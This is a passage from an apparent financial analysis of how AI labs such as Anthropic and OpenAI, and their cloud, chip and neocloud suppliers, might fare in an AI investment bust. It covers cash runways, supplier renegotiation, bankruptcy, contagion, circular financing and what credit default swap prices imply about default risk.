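Anthropic would get through the first year easily in all three cases. If its revenue halved and stayed there, it would run out of money in the summer of 2029. If the $69.8 billion excludes the SpaceXAI rent, the bill could be up to $28 billion higher, and the money would run out about three months sooner.

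Anthropic could gain some time by paying part of the rent it owes Broadcom in notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of these notes. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter, so $10 billion of rent postponed for five years becomes about $15.6 billion. Google and Amazon have also offered Anthropic further financing, but Google can withhold money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, which is likely in a bust.

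Cutting costs would help only modestly. Research took about 80% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and in theory a company can stop research overnight, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments on the idle machines. It would also owe them if it limited free users' access, and serving all its users cost only $2.4 billion in those six months. Laying off staff would save real money, but even halving its costs other than computing would let Anthropic last less than four months longer in the case where revenue halves.

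Stopping research would also drive customers away, because a lab that trains no new models falls behind within months, and Google and Meta could afford to keep training theirs. Amazon, by contrast, could cut its spending after 2000 without the books it sold going out of date.

OpenAI is much less able to absorb a fall in revenue. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, and it would have had to cut them by 52% to break even. It would lose about $44 billion in a year if revenue and costs stayed at that quarter's level, and about $64 billion if revenue halved while costs stayed the same.

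How long OpenAI could bear such losses depends on its cash balance, which it doesn't publish. In March 2026 it announced that investors had committed $122 billion, some of it in later instalments. Its adjusted losses over the next two quarters came to $21 billion. If all the money had arrived and OpenAI had used only enough to cover those losses, it would have had about $100 billion left at the end of September, plus whatever it held before. That $100 billion would last about 2.3 years at the third quarter's rate of loss, or 1.6 years if revenue halved.

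Those estimates are probably too generous, because they leave out the growth in OpenAI's computing bills as Oracle and others finish its data centres. Free users are a bigger burden for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI could limit their use or show them more advertisements. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, so charging each of them $5 more a month would bring in about $6 billion a year if nobody cancelled.

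OpenAI also needs a good market soon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company was seeking private funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had put off any public share sale until 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) calls that valuation a reduced target. If share prices collapse before OpenAI gets its money, Anthropic's fundraising will look much better timed than OpenAI's.

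### Does fast-growing revenue make the labs safer than dot-coms?

The best case for the labs is that, unlike Pets.com, they have customers who pay them very large sums. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about six times Amazon's for all of 2000. By the company's own measure, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

Anthropic also has plenty of room to cut prices, since it spends only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. If it had charged 80% less in the first half of 2026 and sold the same volume, its revenue would still have covered that cost.

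If Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in each of the next two quarters, it would reach an annual rate of about $146 billion, enough to cover even the larger bills due after 2027. That is plausible, but growth had already slowed from 144% to 47% in a single quarter. Large revenue also doesn't guarantee survival, since WorldCom had plenty of it and still went bankrupt. Anthropic has a great deal of cash, but it needs its revenue to double or investors to keep supplying money, which makes it a speculative peer by the definition used here.

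Sceptics reply that the labs' customers may also depend on investors' money. A start-up might charge each user $20 a month for a coding tool, pay a lab $30 a month for each user for the model behind it, and cover the missing $10 with investors' money. The lab is paid in full, but when the investors stop, the start-up has to raise its price or close. Cursor, a coding tool whose developer has raised billions of dollars from investors, was among Anthropic's largest customers in 2025.

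Nobody outside the labs can measure how much of their revenue is like this. Anthropic's prospectus features Walmart, Eli Lilly and Verizon, which all pay out of their own income. Those companies would survive a bust, but they might decide they had been spending too much on AI.

This objection weakens the comparison with healthy businesses, but it matters less for Anthropic's immediate survival. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from investor-funded firms and all of them closed, the company would still have almost three years to adjust (the middle column of the table). OpenAI would have less time, although its many individual subscribers don't depend on venture capital.

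### Paying suppliers less

A lab that survived by shrinking would have to renegotiate its contracts, since computing is by far its largest cost. Its suppliers might agree.

Suppose a lab owes a supplier $10 billion a year for computing that now rents for $4 billion, and the lab can afford only $6 billion. If the supplier insists on $10 billion, the lab goes bankrupt, and the supplier collects $4 billion a year from new customers and has a claim against the lab for the rest, which is unlikely to be paid in full. If the supplier accepts $6 billion, it collects $2 billion a year more than it would from new customers. It might also ask for shares in the lab to make up for some of the $4 billion a year it gives up.

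A hyperscaler can accept a deal like that more easily than a neocloud can, because it doesn't need the full $10 billion to repay its own lenders. But Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers and shareholders. Google might prefer a weaker Anthropic if it thought Gemini would win the customers.

If revenue falls and stays low, Anthropic would most likely renegotiate with its suppliers. It would have at least two years to bargain, and suppliers know it could pay something in the meantime. OpenAI would have to bargain sooner and with less cash, but it would owe some of its suppliers so much that they could hardly afford to let it fail.

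### Who could buy a lab

At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic costs too much for anyone to buy with cash. If its shares fell 90%, it would be worth $150 billion, less than the cash it held in November. A buyer in the first year or two would get that cash back along with the technology, but would also take on the $895.4 billion of commitments. Its suppliers are therefore the most natural buyers. If Google bought Anthropic, the $121.3 billion minimum Anthropic owes Google's cloud business would become a payment from one part of Alphabet to another.

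A buyer would need the founders' consent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders organised holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Both could resist a sale while Anthropic had money, but they would have little bargaining power once it was about to miss a payment.

Competition authorities could object to Google or Microsoft buying a major rival. American regulators sometimes allow such a purchase when the target would otherwise fail and no more suitable buyer exists. Both conditions might well hold in a bust. SpaceX's takeover of xAI in early 2026, which created SpaceXAI, raised less concern because SpaceX wasn't a leading AI developer.

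A rich company may not need to buy a struggling lab. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Microsoft already has rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. If OpenAI were failing, Microsoft could offer jobs to its researchers without taking on its contracts with Oracle and SB Energy. That might save the technology and most of the jobs, but it would not help OpenAI's suppliers.

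### Bankruptcy

American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court protection while it works out what it can pay, and lets it drop contracts it can't afford. Suppose a lab abandons a contract with $100 billion left to pay, and the supplier rents out the same machines for $60 billion. The supplier can claim the missing $40 billion alongside the lab's other unsecured creditors. If they recover 25 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets $10 billion.

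ChatGPT could keep working during a bankruptcy, because the models would still exist and subscribers' payments would cover some of the cost of running them. But a lab is badly suited to a long one. An airline's creditors can at least seize the planes, whereas much of a lab's value depends on employees, who could leave within a week. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

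That gives suppliers another reason to settle early. It also makes a formal bankruptcy less likely than a cheaper contract or a sale, at least while one of the hyperscalers still has money to spend. If every likely buyer were cutting back at once, OpenAI could end up in bankruptcy court because it had no better option.

### Would the American government step in?

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop", by which she meant loan guarantees, could help pay for AI infrastructure. If the government guarantees a $10 billion loan, lenders might accept 5% interest instead of 9%, which saves the borrower $400 million a year, but taxpayers cover the loss if the borrower fails.

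Critics took Friar to be asking for a bailout in advance. She said later that day that OpenAI wasn't seeking a "backstop" and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that America had at least five leading AI developers, so others would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories. In October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

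Sacks's argument is good if a single lab fails. If both OpenAI and Anthropic failed in a bust, Google and Meta would remain, and most customers could switch to another model within weeks. In 2008, by contrast, the government rescued Citigroup and AIG because it feared that their failure would bring down the banks and insurers that dealt with them. A hospital could cope with losing access to Claude much more easily than with losing access to its bank account.

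Politicians might still help a lab for fear that its researchers would move abroad or that foreign investors would buy its technology. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and it could do the same with a lab or become a large customer. Either would be easier to defend than paying off the lab's shareholders. The stronger pressure for a rescue would come from lenders, landlords and pension funds that had relied on the lab's contracts.

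## How one firm's failure would reach the others

OpenAI has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and SB Energy, which are building data centres partly to serve it. Premise 4 of the survival argument is that the failure of a partner like OpenAI would not sink the largest firms. But they would lose a customer, and any shares they owned in it would lose value. They might also have to pay out on guarantees, and nervous lenders might stop funding AI companies altogether.

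Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would earn much lower profits if they lost the labs, but they would probably remain solvent. The effect of a general retreat by lenders is harder to judge, because only mild ones have happened so far.

### Sales to the labs

AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of that total. The table compares the two labs' contracts with the backlogs of three suppliers.

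| Billions of dollars | Total backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2026 | 677 | 220–281 | 45 | 39–48% |
| Amazon's AWS, September 2026 | 578 | 138 | 110 | 43% |
| Oracle, November 2025 | 523 | 300 | None known | 57% |

Microsoft's total comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and the AWS total comes from Sean. The shares are approximate because some contracts state a maximum rather than a fixed amount, and the labs have already paid part of what they owe under others.

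Figures for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's contract backlog are estimates. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* put it at 45% of $625 billion in January 2026, or about $281 billion. Tunguz's *Microsoft resells the frontier* estimates that OpenAI accounted for about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion Microsoft added to its backlog over its last financial year. Without OpenAI, the backlog would still have grown by 25%.

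Alphabet depends mainly on Anthropic, which must pay Google's cloud business at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. Spread evenly, that is about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of the cloud business's current revenue. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, and Zinner notes that Google is one of several companies supplying it.

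The labs account for a much larger share of the backlog than of current revenue because they sign unusually long contracts. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was roughly as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers, but only 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Removing $16.6 billion a quarter from Microsoft in the earlier stress test still left it with plenty of cash.

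Amazon could also withstand losing both labs. If their $248 billion of contracts ran for ten years, they would bring in about $6.2 billion a quarter, less than the $23 billion removed in the stress test. If Amazon lost that $6.2 billion and made the same cuts in building, it would have about $15 billion a quarter left after paying for its leases and purchase contracts.

These comparisons will look worse as the suppliers finish more data centres. If OpenAI failed before Microsoft had built what OpenAI ordered, Microsoft could cancel some of the work, but if it failed two years later, Microsoft would have to pay for empty buildings.

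SpaceX, which some counts include among the hyperscalers, could lose its income from Anthropic faster than the others, because Anthropic will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice. Zinner points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the costs that SpaceX's AI arm would still have to cover if Anthropic left.

Smaller suppliers have far less other income than Microsoft. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the labs' largest commitments equal 3,133 times a year's revenue at Nscale and 2,057 times at SB Energy. Meta is far less exposed. Blake Crawford of the consultancy Fusion Collective, who worries about Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI, told Fierce Network that he had no similar concern about Meta because its plans depend less on other AI companies (*OpenAI in focus as Microsoft's $625B backlog faces scrutiny*).

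### Shares in the labs

Alphabet's net profit fell about 25% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because shares it owns lost value, according to 王. The company's figures support this explanation. Its operating profit rose by about $9.3 billion from a year earlier, but it lost $8.7 billion on shares. In the same quarter of 2025, it had nearly $13 billion of other income, mostly gains on shares, so the change was more than $21 billion before tax. Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, which went public in June, so the loss may have little to do with Anthropic.

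A collapse in Anthropic's shares could cost far more. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its limit. Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, so stakes at those limits would be worth $180 billion and $225 billion. If the shares fell 90%, Amazon could lose up to $162 billion and Google's parent, Alphabet, up to about $202 billion.

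Even those losses would not make either company insolvent. Each had roughly $400 billion of equity at the end of 2025, before it recorded most of this year's gains on Anthropic. The losses would also take no cash out of either company, unless it had planned to sell the shares to pay for data centres. SoftBank is in more danger from a fall in OpenAI's value because it has borrowed heavily.

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025, a stake then worth around $135 billion. It records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses instead of revaluing the stake at each new share price. Xinhua reports that Microsoft had a net gain of $207 million from OpenAI in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier. Much of the rise in OpenAI's value has therefore never appeared in Microsoft's profits, so Microsoft would have less to write off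 if OpenAI failed.

The hyperscalers have promised the labs further money. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion, which falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares in the public sale. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion. Google's money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's arrives in $5 billion steps as new computing capacity becomes available. In a bust, these conditions would limit what Google and Amazon could lose but make it harder for Anthropic to survive.

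Amazon has some protection on money it has already lent. It holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that haven't converted into shares because of the 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by deducting it from what it pays Anthropic for other things, such as the use of its models.

### What Nvidia has promised its customers

Nvidia supports more of its customers than any hyperscaler does. The table lists its main announced commitments, including some it may not have paid in full.

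| Customer | Type of support | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Guarantee on leases in Ohio | Up to 105 |
| OpenAI | Shares | 30 |
| Anthropic | Shares, announced in 2025 | Up to 10 |
| CoreWeave | Promise to buy unsold capacity until 2032 | 6.3 |
| CoreWeave | Shares, bought in January 2026 | 2 |

The table leaves out Nvidia's part of Anthropic's $26.0 billion private share sale in November. It also leaves out Nvidia's loans to AI companies, which NPR describes as large, and smaller neoclouds that Nvidia has invested in.

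The Ohio guarantee, at $105 billion, makes up about 70% of the $153 billion total. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, the landlord would turn to Nvidia, which would want to find another tenant. Spread over the guarantee's 20 years, the full amount would be about $5 billion a year. If the landlord could demand it all at once, Nvidia would face a much larger bill, probably when its own sales were falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, when a promise becomes expensive just as the firm that made it is least able to pay.

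*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) divides Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre sales in the third quarter into $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to neoclouds and leading labs. If every neocloud and leading lab stopped buying, Nvidia's operating profit would fall by nearly half, to about $39 billion a quarter, under the cost structure described earlier. Nvidia could still pay the whole Ohio guarantee from eight months of that profit before tax.

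Nvidia would be in real difficulty if the hyperscalers also halved their orders. Its operating profit would be about $17 billion a quarter, and it would need only about a third of the parts covered by its $279 billion of supply commitments. It could owe around $185 billion for parts it couldn't use. Whether it ran short of cash would depend more on how long its suppliers would wait for payment than on OpenAI's rent.

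Tunguz reports that Nvidia has tightened its financing terms, and that neoclouds and labs bought 44.1% of its data-centre products in the third quarter, down from 45.3% in the second. A fall that small in one quarter could have many causes. But if Nvidia refuses to support the neoclouds, which have no chips of their own, it will depend more on the hyperscalers, which are developing chips to replace Nvidia's.

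Customers can also lose money when a supplier fails. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, customers that had paid in advance might have to seek refunds alongside its other creditors. According to AIStockWire, Microsoft has signed contracts to buy $70.9 billion of computing from other companies, and Meta $65.2 billion. Both could afford to lose a deposit, and in a glut they could replace the computing cheaply.

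### Ordinary supplier finance or inflated demand?

Companies have long helped customers pay for their products. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers sometimes finance airlines. A supplier knows what its product is worth second-hand and may be better able than a bank to find another user for it. Lucent and Nortel lost heavily on loans to customers, but those loans accounted for a fairly small part of their total losses.

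Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is, even if everyone keeps honest accounts. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a lab. The lab spends the $10 billion on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $7 billion of it on chips. The chipmaker and the cloud company report $17 billion of revenue between them, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

That could still be a good investment if the lab uses the computing to build something people will buy. If it doesn't, the chipmaker has shares in a failed lab, and the cloud company may have expanded to meet demand that will disappear.

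The ECB warned in November 2026 that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The BIS had complained in June that companies often disclose little about the terms of these deals, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according to Quartz (2026). Several borrowers can also rely on the same income, even if no asset is pledged twice. For example, OpenAI's payments to Oracle are supposed to cover Oracle's rent, which covers the landlord's loan.

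Supplier financing explains only a modest part of Nvidia's sales. The $42 billion of share purchases in the table equals about a tenth of a year's data-centre sales at the third quarter's pace. With the guarantees, the figure is more than a third, but most of the guarantees cover rent due over many years.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers in effect paid its computing bills, and the money its suppliers had invested went unspent. OpenAI, by contrast, spends about twice what it earns, so roughly half of its demand for computing depends on investors, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

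Some critics, including Zitron, go further and argue that the labs have no real end customers, so the hyperscalers' growth can't last. MZ (2026), who spent most of nine years at Microsoft selling Azure, found that claim "a little fishy". MZ owns Microsoft shares, which could bias that judgment, but the labs' many paying customers, from Walmart to ChatGPT subscribers, are an independent reason to doubt the claim.

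Minevich (2026) writes in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that "one default travels fast" when a supplier and its customer depend on the same revenue. For this reason, he thinks calling the system safe would be even worse than calling it a Ponzi scheme, which he considers irresponsible.

### One failure, followed through

In a hypothetical example, an AI lab pays a cloud giant $20 billion a year for computing and a neocloud $5 billion. The lab then goes bankrupt, and both suppliers rent the capacity to new customers at half the old price. The giant writes off its $30 billion stake in the lab and cancels $40 billion of chip orders. The chipmaker loses those sales, which would have cost it $10 billion to fulfil, and writes off its own $10 billion stake in the lab.

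The table ignores tax and dividends. Profit here is after interest and depreciation.

| Billions of dollars | Cloud giant | Chipmaker | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before the failure | 90 | 65 | 0.6 |
| Rent lost after finding new tenants | −10 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Profit lost on cancelled chip orders | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Stake written off | −30 | −10 | 0 |
| Profit in the following year | 50 | 25 | −1.9 |
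| Equity before the failure | 400 | 150 | 1 |
| Equity a year later | 450 | 175 | −0.9 |

The giant and the chipmaker each lose $40 billion of profit. Only the neocloud becomes insolvent, though it loses just $2.5 billion. It had borrowed nearly the whole price of its chips, and its yearly costs of $4.4 billion barely change when the rent halves.

The giant ends up with more cash than if the lab had survived, because it loses $10 billion in rent but avoids spending $40 billion on chips. This works only if its contracts let it cancel its chip orders, and the chipmaker bears most of the immediate loss. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, has said that if demand changed, Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which make up about two thirds of its capital expenditure.

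The giant would stay profitable even in a harsher scenario, in which it finds no new tenant and loses the full $20 billion. In this scenario, its other AI customers, who pay $60 billion a year, also see the glut and get a 25% price cut. Its profit would fall by another $25 billion, to $25 billion, and would recover to $55 billion in the second year because it can write off the stake only once.

Oracle is closer to the neocloud than to the giant because it has heavy debts and relies on OpenAI. If OpenAI failed after Oracle had finished most of its new sites, premise 4 might well be false for Oracle.

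In the invented chain, the neocloud owes its lenders $9 billion, but its chips sell for $4 billion, so the lenders lose $5 billion. They may then refuse to renew a $3 billion loan to a second neocloud, which could fail too, even though its customers are all still paying and it never did business with the lab.

### When lenders pull back from everyone

Investors already tend to treat AI companies as a group. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion investors had been quoting. The difference came from how people had counted sales through cloud companies, and OpenAI had not lost a customer. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

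Funding for AI companies has also become less steady. Minevich cites figures showing that it fell worldwide from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third. OpenAI's $122 billion round may account for about half of the first-quarter total, so the fall excluding that round was probably much smaller.

If lenders refused to fund any AI company for a year, the four hyperscalers could slow their building and pay for the rest from income and savings. Neoclouds and developers with unfinished sites couldn't wait a year for new funding. As these companies failed, the hyperscalers would lose customers, suppliers and perhaps some deposits, so a credit freeze could hurt even a firm that didn't need to borrow.

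In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the AI boom posed moderate risks to financial stability. By November, central banks sounded more worried. The Bank of England reported that companies were financing AI in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways, which made trouble in one market more likely to spread to another. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027 and to raise it from more sources, including private credit and loans to heavily indebted companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026).

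The bond market can pass on losses even if no hyperscaler misses a payment. Suppose a pension fund buys a twenty-year Amazon bond that pays 5% interest. If investors become nervous and want 6% on such bonds, the bond's price falls by about 11%. The fund will still get all its money if it holds the bond for the full twenty years, but it takes a loss if it has to sell at the lower price. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, reports that hyperscalers now account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run. They have about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in total, which is small compared with their American borrowing.

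In private credit, losses could spread through the separate companies that own data centres. BIS researchers note that banks provide these companies with credit lines, while private funds and insurers hold much of their debt. If one of them can't refinance, its lenders may call on a hyperscaler's guarantee. Funds that have lost money may also lend less to other businesses, including those unrelated to AI.

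The ECB is more worried about investment funds than about banks. Colliander reports that American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares held by the euro area's funds, insurers and other non-banks. If those companies' shares fell by 62.5%, as in the earlier example of a collapsing price-to-earnings ratio, these investors' total shareholdings would lose 10% to 16% of their value. A pension saver could recover from that loss, but a fund that had borrowed to buy the shares might not.

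Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows $20 billion and buys $30 billion of AI shares. If the shares fall 20%, the fund has $24 billion of shares and only $4 billion of its own money. To get back to holding shares worth three times its own money, it must sell $12 billion of them, half of what it has left. The sales push prices down further and may force other funds to sell. If AI shares are hard to sell, funds may sell government bonds instead.

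This nearly brought down Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund that had borrowed to bet on AI. By Colliander's account, its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion in July 2026. The Bank of England found that hedge funds also worsened the autumn's market swings by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. These results are encouraging, though neither episode involved the failure of a major lab or a large data-centre company.

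Euro area banks look well protected. Problem loans were at a record low of 2.2% in September, and the ECB doesn't think banks have large direct exposures to AI assets. But banks increasingly rely on funds and other non-banks for funding, so heavy withdrawals from those funds could affect them indirectly.

Governments may also be less able to help than they were in 2008. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt has reduced their capacity to respond to shocks. In October the French government's ten-year borrowing cost rose above 5% for the first time since 2002, and traders told the Bank that hedge funds cutting their debts had contributed.

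## What share and bond prices say about who is at risk

In October 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about twelve times as much as insuring Amazon's, and Oracle's price was in between. Investors risk their own money on these prices, which rank the companies much as the survival argument does. But the prices probably overstate each company's chance of default, and AI shares fell that autumn partly for reasons that had little to do with debt.

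### Why shares can plunge while debt stays safe

A share's price depends on all the profit investors expect the company to make, while a bond's price depends mostly on whether the company will pay the interest and repay the loan. A lender earns the same whether the company does brilliantly or badly, as long as it can still pay.

Suppose two companies each have a business worth 100, and the value of both businesses falls by 30%.

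| | Little debt | Heavy debt |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 80 |
| Value of the shares before | 90 | 20 |
| Value of the business after the fall | 70 | 70 |
| Value of the shares after | 60 | 0 |
| What lenders can recover | 10 | 70 |

The first company's shareholders lose a third of their money and its lenders lose nothing, while the second company's shareholders lose everything and its lenders lose an eighth of their money. Debt also magnifies the effect of small changes in a company's value on its shares. If both businesses lost only 5% of their value, the first company's shares would fall by less than 6% and the second's by 25%.

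Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, and CoreWeave's fell 12.2% on 4 December. The falls were almost the same size, so we have to look at the price of each company's debt to see which might fail to repay its lenders.

### From an insurance price to a chance of default

The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) gives a fee of 288 basis points for Oracle in mid-October, so insuring $100 of its bonds for five years cost $2.88 a year.

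For the seller to break even, the fee has to equal the average yearly loss, which is the yearly default rate multiplied by the share of the debt that lenders lose. Rearranging that gives an approximate formula:

yearly default rate = swap price / (1 − share of the debt recovered)

CoreWeave's price neared 1,100 basis points on 15 October, according to an Axios figure in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Traders commonly assume that bondholders lose 60% of their money in a default. Dividing 11% by 0.6 gives a default rate of about 18% a year. If that rate holds for five years, the chance of avoiding default is e^(−5 × 0.183), or 40%, and the chance of default is 60%.

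At a slightly higher price of 11.5%, the yearly rate would be about 19% and the five-year chance about 62%. The Economist, quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026), also put the implied chance above 60%.

The table applies the same formula to other companies, again assuming that lenders recover 40%.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Swap price (basis points) | Yearly default rate | Chance of default within five years |
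|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 15 October | 1,100 | 18% | 60% |
| SoftBank | 15 October | 424 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Oracle | 15 October | 288 | 4.8% | 21% |
| Oracle | 4 December | 385 | 6.4% | 27% |
| Intel | 30 October | 128 | 2.1% | 10% |
| Amazon | 30 October | 94 | 1.6% | 8% |

The SoftBank figure comes from Reuters. 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) gives Oracle's December price, and Gelonghui's *对AI融资潮的恐慌再创新高* (2026) gives Amazon's and Intel's highest prices on the morning of 30 October.

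Reuters describes the October prices for Alphabet and Meta as much lower than Oracle's, so their implied chance of default is well below 21%. A price half of Oracle's would imply a chance of about 11%.

Credit default swaps on Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet reached record prices on 30 October. These records are less alarming because earlier prices were very low, as the companies had borrowed little until recently. Prices had also been reaching new highs for months. 财闻's *敲响警钟！英伟达、甲骨文、Alphabet等AI巨头CDS均升至纪录高位* (2026) reported records for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in July.

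The price of insuring Oracle's debt is more worrying. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) reports that by late November investors were pricing both companies' debt like junk, although Oracle still had an investment-grade rating. On 4 December Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The American government was paying about 5%, so lenders wanted roughly 3.5 percentage points more to lend to Oracle. That is close to the swap price, as it should be, since both measure the risk that Oracle will default.

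### Why the true chance is probably lower

Sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking the risk, because CoreWeave would be most likely to default when their other AI investments were losing money too. The formula assumes they only want to break even. Suppose CoreWeave's true default rate is 10% a year. A seller who charges $11 a year to insure $100 of bonds pays out $6 a year on average and keeps $5. The formula treats the whole $11 as expected losses, so it gives a 60% chance of default within five years instead of the true 39%.

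Swap prices probably overstate the risk of default by a larger proportion for safe companies. Amazon would probably default only in a catastrophe that ruined many other investments, so most of its swap price may be payment for taking that risk. In rating agencies' long-run records, fewer than 1% of companies rated as highly as Amazon default within five years, compared with the 8% in the table. For companies with Oracle's rating, the figure is a few percent, compared with 27%. These records may understate the risk for Amazon and Oracle, because few of the companies in them were spending money as fast.

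The 40% recovery rate is also a guess. The invented chip-rental firm's unsecured bondholders recovered only about 12 cents on the dollar. If CoreWeave's bondholders recovered the same share, the same swap price would imply a 46% chance of default instead of 60%, because the swap's seller would lose more in a default.

The price of insurance against default can also rise because more people want to buy it. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* reported in October that investors were buying swaps on technology companies to protect themselves if the AI boom reversed. Someone who owns a lot of AI shares might buy insurance on Oracle's debt, even if they expect Oracle to survive, because the price of that insurance would jump in a crash.

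Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* rejects one harmless explanation for the rising price of insurance against hyperscaler default, which is that banks selling the companies' new bonds buy it while they briefly hold some of them. Apollo is a large lender, so it has an interest in how the market sees corporate debt, but the prices of shares and ordinary bonds also suggest that investors are worried about these companies.

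### Safe and risky debt at the same company

CoreWeave provides the clearest evidence that investors distinguish between debts. Burns reports that its unsecured bonds due in 2031 fell to about 79 cents on the dollar on 20 October. A buyer paying $79.25 would get $9.75 a year, plus $100 in 2031 if CoreWeave repays, a yield of about 16%. Two days later, CoreWeave's secured loans were still trading at about 98 to 99 cents.

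Investors therefore thought that CoreWeave might fail but that its chips and customer contracts would cover most of the secured debt. If they had expected the chips to become worthless, the price of the secured loans would have fallen much further.

Ma reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave, had told Bloomberg a few days earlier that CoreWeave's cost of capital was "actually decreasing". The loan terms in Burns's article only partly support Huang's claim. In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed at 4 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. In March 2026 it paid only 2.25 points above the benchmark on part of its first investment-grade loan, but it pays 5.5 points above the benchmark on its $2.6 billion loan from August. The unsecured bonds it sold at 9.675% in June yielded about 15% by mid-October.

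### Which shares fell, and when

The table lists the sharpest falls between October and early December.

| Date in 2026 | Share price falls | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | CoreWeave 8%, Oracle 6%, Nvidia 3% | OpenAI's revenue lower than investors had thought |
| 14 October | CoreWeave 15% | Worry about data-centre debt |
| 29 October | Alphabet 12.6% | Quarterly results |
| Week to 20 November | Nvidia 23%, Nasdaq 10%, Dow 8% | Interest rates, the midterm elections, Huang's resignation |
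| 4 December | CoreWeave 12.2%, Oracle 9.4%, Nvidia 7.8%, Nasdaq 2.4%, Dow 0.8% | OpenAI's sales flat, Nvidia's accounts late |

Most of the December figures come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). Nvidia's figures come from Croucher for November and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) for December.

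The Dow is an index of thirty large companies, most of them outside technology. In November it fell almost as much as the Nasdaq, so investors were selling nearly everything. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell three times as much as the Dow, and the losses were concentrated in AI companies.

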